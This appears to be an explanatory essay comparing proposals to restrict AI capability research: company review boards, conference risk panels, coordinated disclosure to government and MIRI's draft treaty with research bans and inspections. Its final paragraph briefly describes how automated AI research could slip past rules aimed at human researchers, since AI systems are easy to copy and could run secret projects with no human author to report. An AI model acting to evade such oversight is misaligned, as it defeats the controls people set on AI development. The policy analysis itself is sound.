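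The advice is less clear about capability research. A footnote says a new kind of gradient descent, the basic procedure by which models learn, is so far from any application that its possible consequences are "combinatorially many". That seems to excuse researchers who develop one from saying much about its consequences. But a tentative list of warning signs elsewhere in the document includes techniques that make some activity "vastly more scalable" and work that departs radically from common architectures. The Transformer would have matched the second sign in 2017. A panel could cite the document either to stop a better optimizer or to ignore it.

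### Review boards inside companies

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, want each leading AI company to have a "catastrophic risk review board". It would work roughly like this:

1. Researchers contact the board early, ideally before they start a project or a large training run.
2. The board has at least one member from each of the company's safety, governance and security teams. They read the abstract of a finished paper and decide whether it needs a full review.
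3. The researchers fill in a questionnaire. It asks, among other things, whether the work speeds up the race towards powerful AI and how much it would help careless developers.
4. Within a fixed time, such as two weeks, the board recommends publishing the paper, withholding it or publishing part of it.
5. The company's leaders decide, unless they have agreed to make the board's decisions binding.

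At the rate companies were publishing at the time, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review. That workload is manageable, and the review, unlike most ethics reviews, asks directly about acceleration. The board's weak point is its independence, because it also considers the company's commercial interests, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper their bosses were excited about. They suggest that an outside organisation could run the board in the future.

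They also propose a way for researchers to get credit for papers that the board withholds. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which kept it secret but let him prove later that he had found it first. A company could similarly put a time-stamped paper in an encrypted private repository, with a note explaining why it was secret. The company would publish the paper once another team published something similar. If nobody did, the authors could choose to publish after a set period.

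Releasing a withheld paper once a similar one is published is a sensible way to end secrecy when it stops being useful, and it gives researchers some of the credit they would otherwise lose. But someone has to decide when the two papers are similar enough to justify release. The withheld paper might also contain details that the published one lacks, so it would need another check first.

### Reporting dangerous abilities to a government

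In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) focus much more on what models can do than on how people build them. Someone who found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to agencies and companies that could prepare a defence before the news became public. O'Brien and colleagues modelled this loosely on the private reporting of software flaws. In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

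Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then send the coordinator too many reports, while others might send too few. O'Brien and colleagues took their own working definition from a 2023 executive order. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office.

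The scheme could do a lot to reduce misuse, because it gives defenders a head start and doesn't require anyone to keep a secret forever. It would do little to limit acceleration, because a better training method would normally reach the coordinator only after someone had used it to build a model with a dangerous ability.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most demanding proposal, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Articles VIII and IX extend the halt to research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the limits on computing.

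Article VIII restricts four classes of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to get around the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

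Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

An international body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to sort restricted research into two groups, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could do controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available to the division for review. Nobody could do prohibited research, and member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could move research between the groups, and could revise the definitions as technology changed. Scher's later study of verification suggests registering research plans in advance and using software for much of the checking, in addition to reviewing results before publication.

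Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations likely to break the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of the 5,000, but they would have to rely on everyone else to obey the law or on colleagues to report those who don't.

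The exact scope of the ban is unsettled. *Article VIII*, an undated version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader than the 2025 paper's. It restricts any improvement in developing the most advanced models, dramatic or not, that would make them more capable or AI more efficient, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. *Article IX* from the same source would let inspectors monitor some researchers' whereabouts, while the 2025 paper mentions only their employment.

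A reader suggested tests for Article VIII online, such as banning any system that still worked well after other researchers copied it into a different field. One of the draft's authors replied that the team did not have good answers about the article's details. Scher's later study deliberately leaves the question open. MIRI's *Research*, a list of the team's publications with entries up to September 2026, includes several papers on verification but no revised Article VIII.

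### One paper, four schemes

Suppose a university group and two co-authors from an AI company discover a training method that cuts the computing power needed for a given ability to a third. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement already falls to a third each year, so the paper would be worth about a year of ordinary progress in algorithms. The group and its co-authors have tested the method only on small models, and it has no obvious criminal use.

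Under a voluntary agency review like the NSA's, the authors would send the paper to a government agency when they submitted it to a conference, but only if the agency had asked for papers on training methods and they wanted to cooperate. The agency could request cuts or a delay, and the authors could refuse. If they had already posted a preprint, the agency could ask them to take it down, but posting it would not have broken any rule, and other people would already have copies.

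A company board would probably see the work earlier, but only because two of the authors are employees. The board would spot the problem from its questionnaire, since the method obviously speeds up AI development. The company could then forbid its two employees to publish, but it could not stop the university authors unless they had signed an agreement giving it that right. The university authors might post the paper without the employees' names, although that would break academic rules on credit. If they posted it with the names, the company could do little except discipline its own staff. If everyone agreed to wait, the paper would go into the private repository. That would slow competitors, but the company would still speed up its own development by using the method to train its next model.

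A conference gate would come much later. Technical reviewers would read the paper first. If they or the organisers were worried, a separate risk panel would read it too. The panel could accept the paper, ask the authors to remove the code or a key step, or recommend rejection. Removing a key step would be difficult, since other researchers need it to check the result. Because most flagged papers are likely to be false alarms, the panel may be reluctant to be strict about a method with no obvious victim.

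The preprint would probably already be online, because NeurIPS allows preprints. A conference could refuse any paper posted before the risk review. Some authors would wait to post for the sake of their careers, but others would worry that a competitor might publish first and would choose a different conference.

The treaty is meant to catch the project before there is a paper. The company would be subject to inspections and automated checks of its code, and the university group might have to register its plans. Whether the method would be restricted depends on the treaty's wording. Under the 2025 draft, the division would have to decide whether cutting computing power to a third is a dramatic reduction. The version on the book's website would restrict the method without requiring that decision, as long as developers could use it for the most advanced models.

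If the division classed the method as controlled, it would review the paper before publication. If it classed the method as prohibited, the authors would have to stop work and report their discovery through the secure channel. Posting the paper would then be illegal, and Scher thinks penalties for prohibited research could plausibly include prison, but copies of a posted paper would still spread.

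However, unlike the other three schemes, the treaty has a way to limit the damage after a leak. Inspectors would check that training runs on monitored chips used only approved methods, so a company could read the paper but not use its method in a large data centre. The main gap would be hidden or very small groups of chips. The draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which would need about two years to complete a training run at the treaty's upper limit. With the new method, they could produce an equally capable model in about eight months.

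| Scheme | Coverage | Expertise | Enforceability | Cost to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agency review | Papers that authors choose to send | Depends on whether the agency can hire people who know the field | None | Low, because authors can refuse to wait |
| Company board | Work by the company's own staff | High, but members depend on their employer | Strong over employees, weak over co-authors | Moderate, and a company could hold back findings it dislikes |
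| Conference gate | Papers submitted to that conference | Varied, though good reviewers are already scarce | Can reject a paper but cannot keep it offline | Moderate, because removing details makes results harder to check |
| Coordinated disclosure | Dangerous abilities of models, rarely methods | Specialists in government and industry | Needs a law that requires reporting | Low, and defenders get an early warning |
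| MIRI's treaty | Restricted research in all member countries | Needs a large new staff, who would still have to settle the rules | Criminal penalties, inspections and checks on chips | High for work that needs large models or also improves them, though safety researchers would gain time |

### What each scheme assumes about other countries

A voluntary agency review works best if most of the important authors live in the agency's own country, or at least trust the agency. The Partnership on AI similarly notes that other countries would need equivalents of the US biosecurity board. If our invented authors waited a year at the US government's request, a group in Beijing or Paris that found the same method would have no reason to wait too.

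Review by company boards assumes that careful companies have a lead worth protecting. Wasil and colleagues thought secrecy would make it hard for scientists in authoritarian countries to discover the best algorithms and architectures, because so much of the top talent was in the United States and Britain. DeepSeek's success makes this look too optimistic. By withholding a method, a board could still slow the least careful groups, who may also be the least able to find it themselves.

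A conference, unlike a national agency, can apply the same rule to authors from every country. But this works only if authors everywhere still want to publish there, and a strict conference would lose papers to a more lenient one. Coordinated disclosure requires the weakest assumption, because even if foreign developers reach the same dangerous capability, defenders at home will have had time to prepare for it.

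MIRI's treaty relies on nearly every country joining or giving in to pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but without worldwide enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft would therefore deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement and allow sanctions against anyone working towards superintelligence. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack the facilities involved. The treaty also relies on governments letting inspectors look for secret government programmes. *The Closing Window* (2026), another MIRI study, warns that countries that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research.

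### The case against regulating ideas

Critics of any of these schemes can argue that ideas are extremely hard to regulate, and that a government powerful enough to control them could abuse that power. Caputo explains that regulators have been able to focus on a few big companies because progress came from very large training runs. If progress comes from elsewhere, more groups will take part, and rules are more likely to be "either ineffective or overbearing".

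Scher supports restrictions but lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the ways bad actors could misuse the enforcement tools. Under Article VIII, the division that classifies research could also change the definitions. A scientist accused of prohibited work might be unable to defend it in public, because explaining the method would be another offence. A government could use such a rule against a critic or a foreign competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell. In the United States, constitutional limits on prior restraint would protect many authors but also make the treaty difficult to carry out.

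Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the ban narrow. But they argue that the alternative is worse for freedom, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, could gain unrivalled power. This is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting a certain loss of freedom to prevent something they think is unlikely.

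Supporters have a better reply, which is that review does not have to stop every idea if governments also limit computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year while algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they have the same effect as a twelvefold increase in computing power. Withholding the invented paper, which is worth a factor of three, would then delay the field by

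log 3 ÷ log 12 = 0.44 years

or about five months, even if nobody leaked or rediscovered the method. If a treaty had frozen computing power, algorithms would be the only source of growth, and the same paper would be worth a full year.

The difference is much larger for restrictions that slow all research on algorithms. Suppose such restrictions halve the speed of progress, so that the computing power needed for a given ability takes two years instead of one to fall to a third. The table shows how long the field would take to make a thousandfold gain.

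| | Research at full speed | Research at half speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows fourfold a year | 2.8 years | 3.6 years | About 9 months |
| Computing power is frozen | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 6.3 years |

So a leaky review system could be worth having alongside a limit on chips. Halving the speed may even be a modest assumption, since Scher guesses, speculatively by his own account, that a credible criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The reply supports the other schemes much less, because none of them limits computing power.

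Limits on chips also need to be combined with some limits on research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested improvements to language models at small scale and concluded that restricting hardware would not prevent every gain from better algorithms. Barnett found that only very tight limits on computing would dramatically slow the invention of new algorithms, and suggested combining them with legal measures. *The Closing Window* says governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

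*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long such an arrangement could last by modeling a pause between two rival countries. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can hold for about 19 months. Matched safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32. These periods depend on the example's assumptions, but they are far shorter than the decades MIRI wants. MIRI's draft would allow limits on chip production, which should make cooperation last longer by slowing the growth of computing power.

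AI systems that do research could undo much of this. *The Closing Window* warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate their work, and AI models can already beat human experts at choosing some kinds of experiment. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy, and a small one may run on an ordinary computer. Once such systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need only chips, and there may be no human author to submit a paper for review or report the project to the authorities.
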